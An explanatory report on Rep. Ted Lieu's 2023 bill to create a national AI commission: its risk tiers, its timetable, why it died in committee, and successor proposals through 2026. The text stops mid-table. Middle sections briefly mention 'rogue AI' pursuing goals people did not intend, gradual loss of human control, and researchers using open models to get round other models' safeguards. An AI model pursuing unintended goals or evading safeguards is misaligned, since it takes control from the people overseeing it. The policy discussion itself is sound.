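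These risk tiers resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, and Sokler and colleagues wrote that the bill's approach "directly mirrors" the European one. The European Parliament had approved its version of the act on 14 June 2023, six days before Lieu introduced the bill, as the National Law Review noted.

The European law bans a few uses of AI as unacceptable, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems mainly need to be transparent, so a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The law sets almost no special requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

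Lieu and his cosponsors borrowed the labels but left the Commission to define them. They did not give examples, say what rules should apply to each tier, or say whether Congress should ban applications with unacceptable risks. They also wrote "high or limited risks" as a single item, so it is unclear whether they wanted one middle tier or two. The difference could matter a lot to a company, which under the European law might have to document and test a high-risk product but only add a notice to a limited-risk one.

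The tiers suited Lieu's view of AI. His smart toaster would have been a minimal risk, and a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would have been an unacceptable one. Tiers can also separate uses of the same technology. The Commission could have put facial recognition in a low tier when it unlocks a phone and in a high tier when it helps police identify suspects.

The bill also directed the Commission to build on earlier federal work. At Georgetown, Lieu called NIST's Risk Management Framework "pretty good" and suggested making parts of it mandatory. This could have worked well with the tiers, which would have identified the uses that needed rules, while the framework would have described what organisations should do about them. A company selling hiring software might have had to put someone in charge of AI risk and test for discrimination, while a toaster manufacturer would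 not.

The bill also directed the Commission to consider "international best practices". This fitted the idea Lieu had described at Georgetown of watching how the European law worked and copying it "if it's really great".

The Commission would probably have finished too early to learn much about whether the European Union's AI Act worked, though it could have studied what the law required and how companies were preparing. In July 2023 the European institutions still had to negotiate the final text, according to Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023). The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties applied in stages. If Congress had created the Commission at the start of 2024, its final report would have been due in February 2025, the same month that the law's bans began to apply. Most of the duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by March 2026, when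 the Commission would have closed.

### The clause on powerful general-purpose systems

When recommending structures, the Commission would also have had to consider "the feasibility of an oversight structure" for "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose". No other clause in the bill singles out some AI systems for being powerful. The Commission would have had to consider whether such oversight was possible, but not to design it. The bill did not define "powerful" or "general purpose". Altman's licensing proposal had left a similar question open a month earlier.

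The bill may include this clause because of concern about catastrophic risk. Lieu had signed the statement on extinction three weeks earlier, and people who worry about extinction are usually thinking of powerful general-purpose systems. The clause also resembles the Future of Life Institute's request for a central authority in its endorsement.

The Brookings event, which was about frontier AI (the most advanced models), provides stronger evidence. Lieu ended his explanation of the bill by saying he wanted "this commission to look at frontier AI". When Korinek asked about his main concerns, Lieu began with AI that could destroy the world. He talked about nuclear weapons and said he was working on a bill to reduce the risk of people learning from a language model how to make a virus that could cause a pandemic.

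Lieu said that students of Kevin Esvelt, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had needed about an hour with AI applications to find a way to design a harmful virus. A plan is much easier to produce than a working virus, but Lieu noted that companies already make viruses to order. He thought Congress should consider letting agencies tell AI companies to improve their safeguards. He also asked whether the government should allow open-source models as large as Meta's Llama 2, because users can more easily remove the models' safeguards. He had not made up his mind, and had put the question to the energy secretary, whose department works on nuclear proliferation.

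However, the bill never mentions extinction, loss of control or weapons, though its sponsors wrote plainly about such dangers in their bills on nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also left general-purpose systems out of its summary of the commission's tasks. Lieu may have emphasised frontier AI in September because Brookings had invited him to talk about it.

There were also more ordinary reasons for the clause, since general-purpose models had no regulator of their own and could be biased or inaccurate in many uses. The sponsors probably meant to let the Commission study catastrophic risk without requiring it to. Commissioners who considered extinction risk a distraction could have fulfilled this duty by writing about unreliable chatbots.

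The clause also called for a "careful, evidence-based approach". That standard is sensible for most rules but hard to apply to a disaster that has not happened. Lieu told Brookings that he wanted to wait some time to see which predicted harms came true. He said that perhaps none of "67 harms" would, or perhaps there would be three and "one really huge harm we haven't even thought of".

Congress can reasonably wait to legislate when the harm from the first cases can be remedied. If hiring software discriminates, for example, regulators can order changes and courts can compensate the applicants. But a law passed after someone used a model to start a pandemic would not undo the deaths. For dangers like this, the Commission would have needed indirect evidence, such as tests of how much a model could help an untrained person make a virus.

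### Why tiers for applications miss some dangers

A regulator who sorts applications into tiers has to know what each product is for. That is clear for a hiring program but not for a large language model. A school might use one as a homework tutor, which a regulator could put in a low tier. But if the model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, the tutor may be able to as well. Putting biological weapons development in the unacceptable tier would not solve this, because terrorists would not tell the regulator that they planned to use the model that way.

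Korinek also noted that researchers had used Meta's open model Llama to find ways around the safeguards of other companies' language models. A regulator that evaluated a chatbot on its own might therefore judge it safe and miss a weakness that people could find with a different model.

Some of the dangers discussed at Brookings did not come from any single application. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, divided catastrophic risks into malicious use, accidents, structural risks and rogue AI. He used "structural risks" to mean that competition could push companies to neglect safety and hand over more and more decisions to AI, until people had little real control. Each step could seem harmless, such as letting AI draft emails and then suggest marketing ideas. He used "rogue AI" to mean systems that pursue goals people did not intend. He gave malicious use and structural risks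 a higher priority for the next few years.

One alternative is to regulate the model itself. Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist on the same panel, wanted developers to register their largest models with a national agency before anyone could sell them or buy access to them. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training data and capabilities, and how they had tested it. Hadfield called registration a "seed crystal" for an AI agency, which could later add licences and safety standards. The agency could cancel a registration if a company supplied its model to a prohibited customer.

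Lieu was open to this idea but doubted it would help much. He said training such models took so many expensive chips and so much electricity that "we basically know" which companies were doing it. Hadfield disagreed, saying the public knew the size and training data of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but not those of the biggest models since. Her argument is more convincing, because a regulator can know that a company is training a model without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

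Adam Thierer, the R Street critic of a dedicated AI agency, also spoke at the event. He said that controls on chips, data centres and open-source models threatened to become an "all-out war on computation". He considered global government control of technology a real danger and extinction from AI only a hypothetical one. He also asked how the United States would get other countries to follow the same rules. That objection is stronger against a worldwide system of controls than against Hadfield's register, which would mainly collect information from companies. But the register would still not cover models downloaded from developers abroad.

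The Commission could have recommended risk tiers for applications and separate rules for general-purpose models, as the European Union did in the final version of its AI Act, which has extra requirements for the most capable models. The American bill mentioned powerful general-purpose systems only in the Commission's duty about government structures, while the duty about risk tiers covered only applications. If the commissioners had read these duties narrowly, they might have recommended a new body to oversee powerful models without recommending any rules for it to enforce. But the final report had to contain a "comprehensive" framework, so they could also have decided to recommend such rules.

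### The calendar

The bill required three reports to Congress and the president. The interim report would have contained findings and proposals for urgent action, and the final report would have set out the full regulatory framework. The Commission would then have continued for another year to write a follow-up report with new findings and revised recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan lawmakers aim to create AI commission with new bill* described the schedule as three reports over two years.

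If the bill had become law on 1 January 2024 and the Commission had used all the time available, these would have been the dates:

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 45 days after enactment | 15 February 2024 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 1 March 2024 |
| Interim report | Six months after the appointment of all members | 15 August 2024 |
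| Final report | Six months after the interim report | 15 February 2025 |
| Follow-up report | One year after the final report | 15 February 2026 |
| End of the Commission | 30 days after the follow-up report | 17 March 2026 |

Between its first meeting and its interim report, the Commission would have had only five and a half months to hire staff, collect information from agencies and agree on any urgent proposals.

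Only the interim report would have reached the Congress that created the Commission, and it would have arrived less than three months before the November 2024 election. By the time the final report was due, a new Congress had taken office and Donald Trump had replaced Biden. The bill appointed commissioners for the life of the Commission, so the eight chosen by Biden would have kept their seats and helped write binding rules for Trump to consider.

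These dates would have held only if the president and the party leaders had made every appointment on time. If a leader had filled the last seat three months late, on 15 May 2024, the interim report would have been due on 15 November, after the election, the final report in May 2025, and the follow-up in May 2026. If that seat had stayed empty, none of the reports would have had a deadline.

Under the bill, a vacancy would not have affected the Commission's powers. The other members could have kept working and chosen to report early, but they would have had no legal duty to report by any particular date. The Commission would have ended 30 days after it submitted the follow-up report, so if it never submitted one, it could have continued to exist until Congress abolished it.

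Even on schedule, the Commission would have had trouble keeping up with AI. Its final report would have been due in the month that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its follow-up in the month that the company released Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two estimates are not exactly comparable, because METR corrected its statistical method between the publications, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Both estimates are also very uncertain. METR's range for the older model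 was 32 to 106 minutes, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer one. Even from the top of the first range to the bottom of the second, the length of task tripled in a year. Progress was less clear outside software. METR's tests in November 2026 found that models were still weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Commission could have updated its advice once, in the follow-up report, before closing a month later.

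## Why the bill died in committee

The Commission bill died because the House Science Committee never took it up. Most House bills fail at this stage, and this one had a sponsor in the minority party and no visible support from House leaders. Later events, such as the removal of Speaker Kevin McCarthy and Buck's resignation, may have hurt its chances further, but they don't explain why the committee did nothing with it in the summer of 2023.

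### The legislative record

The House referred the bill to the Science Committee on 20 June 2023, the day Lieu introduced it. The House's history of the bill shows no hearing, markup or other action after that date. The committee did hear from AI experts that month, including the CSET director who said the country might need a new body to license AI software, but that was a general hearing on AI.

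Ten members cosponsored the bill, five from each party, according to the House list of sponsors. The Republicans were Buck, Robert Wittman of Virginia, Zachary Nunn of Iowa, Marcus Molinaro of New York and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The Democrats were Eshoo, Christopher Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, Abigail Spanberger of Virginia and Pramila Jayapal of Washington. Counting Lieu, the bill had 11 supporters in a House of 435. The nuclear launch bill had 25 cosponsors and got no further, so more cosponsors might not have helped.

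It is unclear whether Sen. Brian Schatz ever filed the companion bill. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in June 2023 that Schatz "will be introducing" one, but the House bill's records list no Senate counterpart. A Senate version would have given the proposal a second chance, in a chamber that Democrats controlled.

The House bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The odds against any House bill

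Few House bills become law. The figures for 2023 come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024), and those for 2024 from the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bills introduced | 6,903 | 3,653 | 10,556 | |
| Sent to the full House by a committee | 274 | 557 | 831 | 7.9% |
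| Passed by the House | 186 | 474 | 660 | 6.3% |
| Became law | 23 | 159 | 182 | 1.7% |

The last row includes a few joint resolutions, which can also become law. One member introduced 521 spending bills on a single day in March 2023, none of which went any further. Counting them as one bill raises the share that became law to only 1.8%.

More than nine in ten House bills never won committee approval. From that rate alone, one would have expected the Commission bill to die in committee.

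Lieu's chances were probably worse than average because he was a Democrat in a Republican House. In *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, Volden and Wiseman (2025) rated members of Congress on the bills they sponsored, how far those bills got and how substantial they were. The House average was 1.0, with majority-party members averaging 1.44 and minority-party members 0.55. Committee chairs had the highest average, 2.47, but only about one of each chair's own bills became law.

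The bill's five Republican cosponsors may have made up for some of this. The same researchers say that members who work with the other party are much more effective than those who do not. They ranked Molinaro seventh among House Republicans, and the House passed nine of the 45 bills he sponsored. But cosponsoring a bill takes little effort and does not show that Molinaro pressed the Science Committee to act on this one.

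The committee could move quickly when it wanted to. In March 2023 a member introduced a bill to have NIST coordinate research on new synthetic opioids and xylazine, a sedative found in illegal drugs. The committee reported it six weeks later, the House passed it within another week, and it became law in December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars, Final* shows that early in 2023 the House passed three of the committee's bills without a committee report, each within a month of its introduction, using a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. One was about licences for commercial remote sensing systems, such as imaging satellites.

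These bills were narrower than Lieu's and probably easier to agree on. A member could vote for research on dangerous drugs without taking a position on how to regulate an industry. The Commission bill also postponed the hard choices, but it required the Commission to recommend binding rules, which gave opponents of regulation a reason to stop it early.

The 118th Congress was also unusually unproductive. It enacted 274 laws, close to the totals of the early 2010s, when Republicans also controlled the House under a Democratic president. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported more than 350 for the previous Congress and an average of more than 380 since 1989. It counted just under 150 for the 118th because it was published a few days before that Congress ended. It attributed the low output to divided control of the government, fighting among House Republicans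 and low trust between the parties.

The low number of laws Congress passed can explain only a small part of the bill's failure. Even if Congress had passed laws at its average rate since 1989, most bills would still have died, and a bill that had not left its first committee would have been unlikely to be among the additional ones passed.

### House leaders in 2023

In a briefing on 5 July 2023, soon after the bill's introduction, Sokler and colleagues called its future uncertain because House leaders had given no sign of support and because Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced his own plan. The other explanations depend on later events, and the evidence linking them to this bill is mostly timing.

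Sokler and colleagues could not tell whether Republican leaders would back bipartisan AI bills or promote their party's own. They thought a successful bill would need to appeal to both parties, because Congress was divided, with narrow margins in both chambers. The Commission bill had that appeal, but someone in charge still had to schedule it. Leaders were busy, so their two weeks of silence meant little when the briefing came out, but it meant more as months passed without committee action.

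In late April 2023, McCarthy invited two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to brief members of both parties on AI, Fox News (2023) reported. He had taken a group of members to the university more than a year earlier, and had asked it to develop a course for the House Intelligence Committee and others. He also said he had spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman about coming to talk to members. When a reporter asked whether Congress should start regulating AI, McCarthy said it should first "gather all the information".

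McCarthy could agree with Lieu that members needed to learn more about AI and still see no reason to bring up the bill. He could organise briefings himself whenever he liked, without committing to anything. To get the commission, he would have had to help pass a law that gave President Biden eight appointments and required a plan for binding regulation.

McCarthy made his remarks about two months before Lieu introduced the bill, so they are evidence of his general attitude but do not show that he opposed the bill. They are consistent with the committee's inaction that summer, which events after he lost the speakership cannot explain.

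Buck wanted Congress to pass the bill quickly, and he was the bill's best link to Republican leaders. But he did not sit on the Science Committee and could not put the bill on the committee's agenda.

Some Republicans interested in AI were still undecided about whether to regulate it through a dedicated agency or sector by sector. In September 2023 Jay Obernolte told a Politico event that Congress had yet to work this out, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*. The Commission was meant to help with this choice, so members' uncertainty was as much a reason to pass the bill as to leave it alone, and does not by itself explain the committee's inaction.

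### Schumer's plan

On 21 June 2023, the day after Lieu introduced the bill, Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation framework, a strategy for writing AI legislation, but did not introduce a bill. He planned to hold a series of expert meetings, called AI Insight Forums, starting later that year. Sokler and colleagues noted that Schumer and Lieu both wanted to use expert advice to produce comprehensive, bipartisan rules fairly quickly.

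When someone at the Georgetown event on 22 June asked how the announcement would affect his bill, Lieu played it down. He pointed out that Schumer "didn't actually introduce any legislation" and said Schumer's plan to bring experts together "sounds like a commission to me".

Lieu and Schumer were both asking Congress to listen to experts first, but this similarity was a problem for Lieu. If senators could get expert advice from Schumer's forums, they had less need for a commission that would take months to set up. Schumer could hold the forums without a vote in either chamber, an appropriation or the president's signature. He would also have more control over them than over the commission, where he would have chosen only three of the 20 members.

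Schumer's plan and the bill appeared a day apart, which is consistent with the plan having hurt the bill's chances. Sokler and colleagues wrote that his efforts might frustrate the bill, but that was a prediction. The plan could have affected the Senate more than the House. Schatz, a Democrat, would have had to ask his colleagues to support a commission while their own leader was promoting something else. If he never filed the companion bill, this is a plausible reason, though there is no direct evidence for it.

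It is harder to see how Schumer could have stopped the bill in the House. He had no power over the Science Committee, whose Republican majority had no obvious reason to wait for him. McCarthy had dismissed Schumer's earlier framework, which called for outside experts to review AI products before release. He called Schumer's approach "political" and told Fox News that a man who used a flip phone should perhaps not be talking about AI. House Republicans who distrusted Schumer's plan might have preferred a commission on which their party had half the appointments.

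### The Speaker's removal and Biden's order

In October 2023 McCarthy became the first Speaker the House had ever voted to remove. Republicans went through four rounds of candidates before the House elected Mike Johnson of Louisiana, according to National Journal's *2023 legislative record and key events for the 118th Congress* (2024). The fight lasted much of the month and halted most work on the House floor.

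When McCarthy was removed as Speaker, the bill had been in committee for more than three months without a markup, so it was not ready for a vote that his removal could have delayed. The change of Speaker probably mattered more for what came next. In February 2024, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House Task Force, which gave the House a bipartisan group to study AI without a new law. Law360 reported at the time of the announcement that the Commission bill "never moved."

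In October, President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI that covered security, safety testing and fraud committed with AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and he could issue it without waiting for Congress.

The executive order might have made the Commission seem less urgent, because federal agencies now had new work on AI. But it could also have strengthened the case for the bill, because the Commission would have reviewed how agencies oversaw AI and there was now more to review. An executive order also cannot replace a statute. A later president can revoke it, and it cannot create the kind of comprehensive legal framework that the Commission was supposed to propose.

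The order may also have hurt the bill by making AI policy more partisan. By June 2024, House Republicans openly opposed the order, and some may have become more suspicious of any AI proposal from a Democrat. This is an inference, and it applies only to the period after October 2023.

### Republican leaders in 2024

The clearest evidence of Republican resistance comes from a meeting in June 2024, a year after the bill was introduced. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House's AI working group to discuss AI. Axios, citing one person in the room, reported that they had serious concerns about regulating AI and opposed both Biden's order and a bipartisan Senate plan for AI. The person said House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licences, spent money on research or burdened new developers.

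Read literally, this list did not rule out the Commission bill, which created no regulator, required no licences and authorised no spending. But leaders who opposed a dedicated AI agency had little reason to set up a group of experts who might recommend one.

Senate Republicans had similar views. Todd Young of Indiana, who had worked on the Senate plan with Schumer, said there should be "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime", and that every AI bill with a chance in the Senate that year was consistent with this. The Senate plan called for $32 billion a year for AI work outside defence, but Axios thought a package of that size was unlikely to pass in 2024. Young's office was more hopeful about modest bills that did not authorise new money, which it called "base hits".

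Lieu disputed the idea that the House was divided along party lines. He said he was surprised by how "unfamiliar" Scalise was with the House Task Force, and that its members in both parties wanted to encourage innovation while reducing harm. He said they were focusing on national security and American competitiveness, as Johnson had asked. In the remarks Axios quoted, Lieu defended the House Task Force but did not argue for the Commission.

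The account of the meeting relies on one unnamed person, and Axios does not report that anyone there discussed the Commission bill. Republican leaders might have held the same views in June 2023, but this report cannot prove it. Their position may also have hardened after the bill's introduction, since the order and the Senate plan both came later, and Axios noted that the coming election gave the parties less reason to cooperate.

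The Science Committee's choices are stronger evidence for 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* records that the committee approved all nine AI bills in a markup held that year by its chair, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican. The Commission bill's record shows no markup, so it was not among them. The committee clearly had the time and the will to work on AI, so it must have either passed over the Commission bill or not considered it. Lucas's reasons are unclear, but he opened the markup by quoting Johnson on the House Task Force, which suggests he saw the Task Force as the place for the wider questions the Commission would have studied.

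### The loss of Buck and Eshoo

Buck resigned from the House in March 2024, with more than nine months of the Congress left. The bill lost its leading Republican sponsor, who had done the most to explain it to conservatives. Four Republican cosponsors remained, but none had been as closely identified with it.

The 118th Congress enacted more than four-fifths of its laws after Buck left. PolitiFact found that it had enacted 42 of the 11,877 bills introduced by 26 March 2024, or 0.4%, and the final total was 274. Many bills that seemed unlikely to pass in March therefore still had a chance, and a Republican sponsor could have been useful in the last months.

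The bill had already gone nine months without a hearing when Buck resigned from the House. His resignation may have removed a chance of reviving it, but it did not cause the earlier inaction.

Eshoo's retirement mattered even less. She announced in November 2023 that she would not run again, but she served until the end of the Congress and could have kept working on the bill. Her departure mattered more for any attempt to reintroduce it in 2025, when Lieu would have needed new partners in both parties.

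### The defence bill and other large laws

A bill that fails in committee can still become law as part of a larger one. Members try to attach their proposals, known as riders, to bills that Congress passes nearly every year because the government needs them, such as the annual defence authorisation act and the bills that fund federal agencies. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI through a defence act.

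Even in a Republican House, Democrats could get their proposals enacted as part of other laws. Volden and Wiseman ranked Joaquin Castro of Texas as the most effective House Democrat of the 118th Congress. None of his 30 bills became law on its own, but Congress put much of the text of ten of them into other laws, including the defence act for 2024. It did the same with 11 bills by Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican. The official figure of 1.7% therefore understates the share of members' proposals that became law.

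The timing in 2023 was bad for the Commission bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill on 21 June, the day after Lieu introduced the Commission bill. The committee had gone through more than 800 amendments in a 17-hour meeting, according to MeriTalk. Members could then seek floor votes on further amendments, but the Rules Committee decides which ones the House debates. They filed about 1,500, and the Rules Committee allowed nearly 300.

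The next year's defence bill gave them another opportunity. Members filed more than 1,300 amendments, and the Rules Committee allowed 350, MeriTalk reported. About a quarter got through this stage, far better than the odds for an ordinary bill. But an amendment still had to pass the House and then survive negotiations with the Senate.

It is unclear whether Lieu, Buck or anyone else offered the Commission bill as an amendment in either year. Any such amendment failed, since Congress never created the Commission. If nobody offered one, the bill's supporters passed up one of the few realistic ways around the Science Committee. The proposal mostly concerned civilian uses of AI, so it fit less naturally in a defence bill than the National Security Commission on AI had.

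In December 2024, Congress had one more large bill to pass, to keep the government funded. According to Axios, negotiators first produced a package of nearly 1,550 pages, with riders on health care, investment in China and a football stadium in Washington, among other subjects. Congress passed a much shorter version. Some of the proposals that leaders removed became law separately, and others died with the session. A rider needs someone in the negotiations who wants it enough to trade for it. By then the Commission bill had lost its main Republican sponsor, and Lieu had spent most of the year helping to lead the House Task Force.

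## What was proposed or set up in their place

In January 2023, Lieu proposed that experts advise Congress, which would then create a regulator. The House instead sought advice from a group of its own members, who recommended relying on existing regulators. By 2026, members of both parties, including Lieu, had written bills to regulate the most powerful AI models directly. The bills assigned this work to the Commerce Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and none had become law by the end of November 2026.

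### The House Task Force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2024, eight months after Lieu introduced the Commission bill. Each appointed 12 House members to represent the committees that dealt with AI (Speaker Mike Johnson's office, 2024). Jay Obernolte chaired the group and Lieu was co-chair.

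The two leaders could set up the House Task Force without passing a law, waiting for the Senate or finding money for a separate body. They also kept control of the appointments, whereas the Commission bill would have let President Biden appoint eight of the 20 commissioners. But people with backgrounds in computer science, civil society or industry would have written the Commission's recommendations. The Task Force could listen to such people, but only politicians would decide what went into its report.

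Only two of the 11 members who had sponsored or cosponsored the Commission bill, Lieu and Eshoo, joined the House Task Force. None of the bill's five Republican cosponsors did. Obernolte, the Task Force's Republican leader, had argued in 2023 that Congress could deal with complex technology itself.

Johnson and Jeffries also asked for less than the Commission bill had. They wanted the House Task Force to explore how the country could keep its lead in AI while considering guardrails "that may be appropriate", whereas the Commission would have had to recommend a binding regulatory framework. The Task Force was supposed to consult the committees that would later handle its proposals. This made the proposals more likely to survive in committee, but also less likely to include anything that committee members would oppose.

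The group published its report on 17 December 2024, ten months after its creation. It contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 14 areas, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. If the Commission bill had become law at the start of 2024, the Commission's final report would have been due only two months later than this one.

The House Task Force chose the sectoral approach on the question that had divided Lieu and Buck. It recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework" (quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*), with no dedicated AI agency at the centre. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) identified regulation by sector and making policy in small steps as the report's two main ideas. Buck had left Congress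 by then, but the report was close to his view that oversight should be dispersed within the government. Lieu could accept it without much difficulty, since he had called himself "agnostic" on the question in September 2023.

The report is good evidence of what both parties in the House could accept at the end of 2024, but weaker evidence of what the Commission would have recommended. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called it a "consensus-driven" product of a group divided equally between the parties. Republican leaders had reportedly decided in June 2024 not to support bills that created agencies, so a group that needed Republican agreement was unlikely to propose a new agency, whatever its members thought of the arguments for one.

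### The American Leadership in AI Act

The House Task Force finished its work 17 days before the 118th Congress ended, so its members had almost no time to turn the recommendations into law. Lieu and Obernolte returned to the recommendations 16 months later. On 27 April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

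Most of the package would support AI or help people test it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safety rules, said the package covered standards and evaluation, research infrastructure, government procurement, education, whistleblower protections and deepfakes. In *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, MacKenzie described the standards for AI companies as voluntary, so a company could ignore them. In 2023, Lieu had complained that companies could ignore NIST's Risk Management Framework for the same reason.

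MacKenzie's list of subjects does not include an advisory commission, which suggests, but does not prove, that Lieu left the Commission bill out of the package. He does not appear to have reintroduced it on its own either. By 2026 he had less reason to, because Congress had its own report with 89 recommendations and he was working on bills that would regulate AI companies without waiting for more advice.

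The House sent the package to the Science Committee and six others, as GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) records. None had held a markup by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Two later commissions

House Democrats set up their own group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. It is a party body that prepares AI policies for a Democratic majority and, despite its name, has little in common with the Commission that Lieu proposed in 2023. It consulted companies, unions, academics and advocacy groups, but did not have to reach agreement with Republicans.

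In June 2026 Lieu told reporters that the group would have a framework to propose to Jeffries "by the end of the year", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). It is unclear whether Jeffries had received it by the start of December.

The closest successor to the commission-first idea was a Senate bill to create an Economy of the Future Commission. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who had helped plan the Senate's AI briefings in 2023, introduced it on 11 March 2026. They wanted "practical, bipartisan solutions" to the effects of AI on work and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*.

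The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have this commission recommend laws on AI education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxation and competitiveness. The commission's first report would estimate how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, and state how confident the members are in those estimates. The bill also covers a few regulatory matters, such as safety rules for self-driving vehicles, but it does not address who should regulate AI companies or propose limits on what they can build.

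Warner and Rounds avoided several weaknesses of Lieu's bill. Their bill provided $5.25 million, so the commission would not have to wait for a separate appropriation. Its reports would be due seven and 13 months after the bill became law, whether or not the leaders had filled every seat. Seven members would make a quorum, and nobody with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work could serve. The commission could also subpoena witnesses and documents if both co-chairs, one from each party, signed the order.

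The appointments would be less balanced than in Lieu's bill. In each chamber, the majority's leader would choose three voting members and the minority's leader two, so a party that controlled both chambers would appoint six of the ten and could win a vote alone. The other party could not count on blocking a vote by staying away, because four deputy secretaries from government departments would be nonvoting members, and any one of them could complete the quorum.

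| | Commission bill (2023) | House Task Force (2024) | House Democrats' commission | Economy of the Future Commission (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 people with backgrounds in AI, civil society, industry or government | 24 members of the House | House Democrats, under three co-chairs | Four members of Congress and six outside experts, plus four officials without a vote |
| Party balance | Ten appointees each | 12 members each | Democrats only | Six to four if one party controls both chambers |
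| Task | Recommend binding rules and who should oversee AI | Recommend AI policy, with guardrails where appropriate | Prepare AI policy for a Democratic majority | Recommend laws on jobs, training, taxes and competitiveness |
| Output | Three reports over about two years | One report, in December 2024 | A framework, promised by the end of 2026 | Two reports within 13 months |

The Senate referred the Warner–Rounds bill to its Commerce Committee. Starting with a commission may suit the study of AI's effect on jobs better than it suited AI regulation in 2023, because economists still disagree about how many jobs AI will replace, and a mistaken forecast can be corrected in the next report. By the summer of 2026, members of Congress had largely stopped asking for another study on the safety of the most powerful models.

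### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

The first detailed proposal came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee the largest AI developers. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models with the cooperation of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The draft would have established it in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

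The rules would have applied to companies that had trained one of the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following it. Each violation could have led to a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

In return, companies would have been exempt for three years from state laws on how they develop AI. This preemption split supporters of the Commission bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council backed the draft, while Public Citizen criticised its preemption of state laws. In 2023, both had endorsed the Commission bill, which did not require them to agree on any rules.

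Lieu opposed the draft as well. On the day of its release, he and the other leaders of the House Democrats' commission said in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu told Roll Call that the statement did not speak for the party's leaders. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was also unenthusiastic about the draft. He favoured preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

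Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, which as a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

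### Who would enforce the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules, register the largest developers and receive their reports of safety incidents, but could not fine a company for breaking those rules. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, would have to sue. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the strongest power, to suspend or restrict a model in an emergency.

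A company's duties would depend on its size, as set out in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office:

| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Main additional duties |
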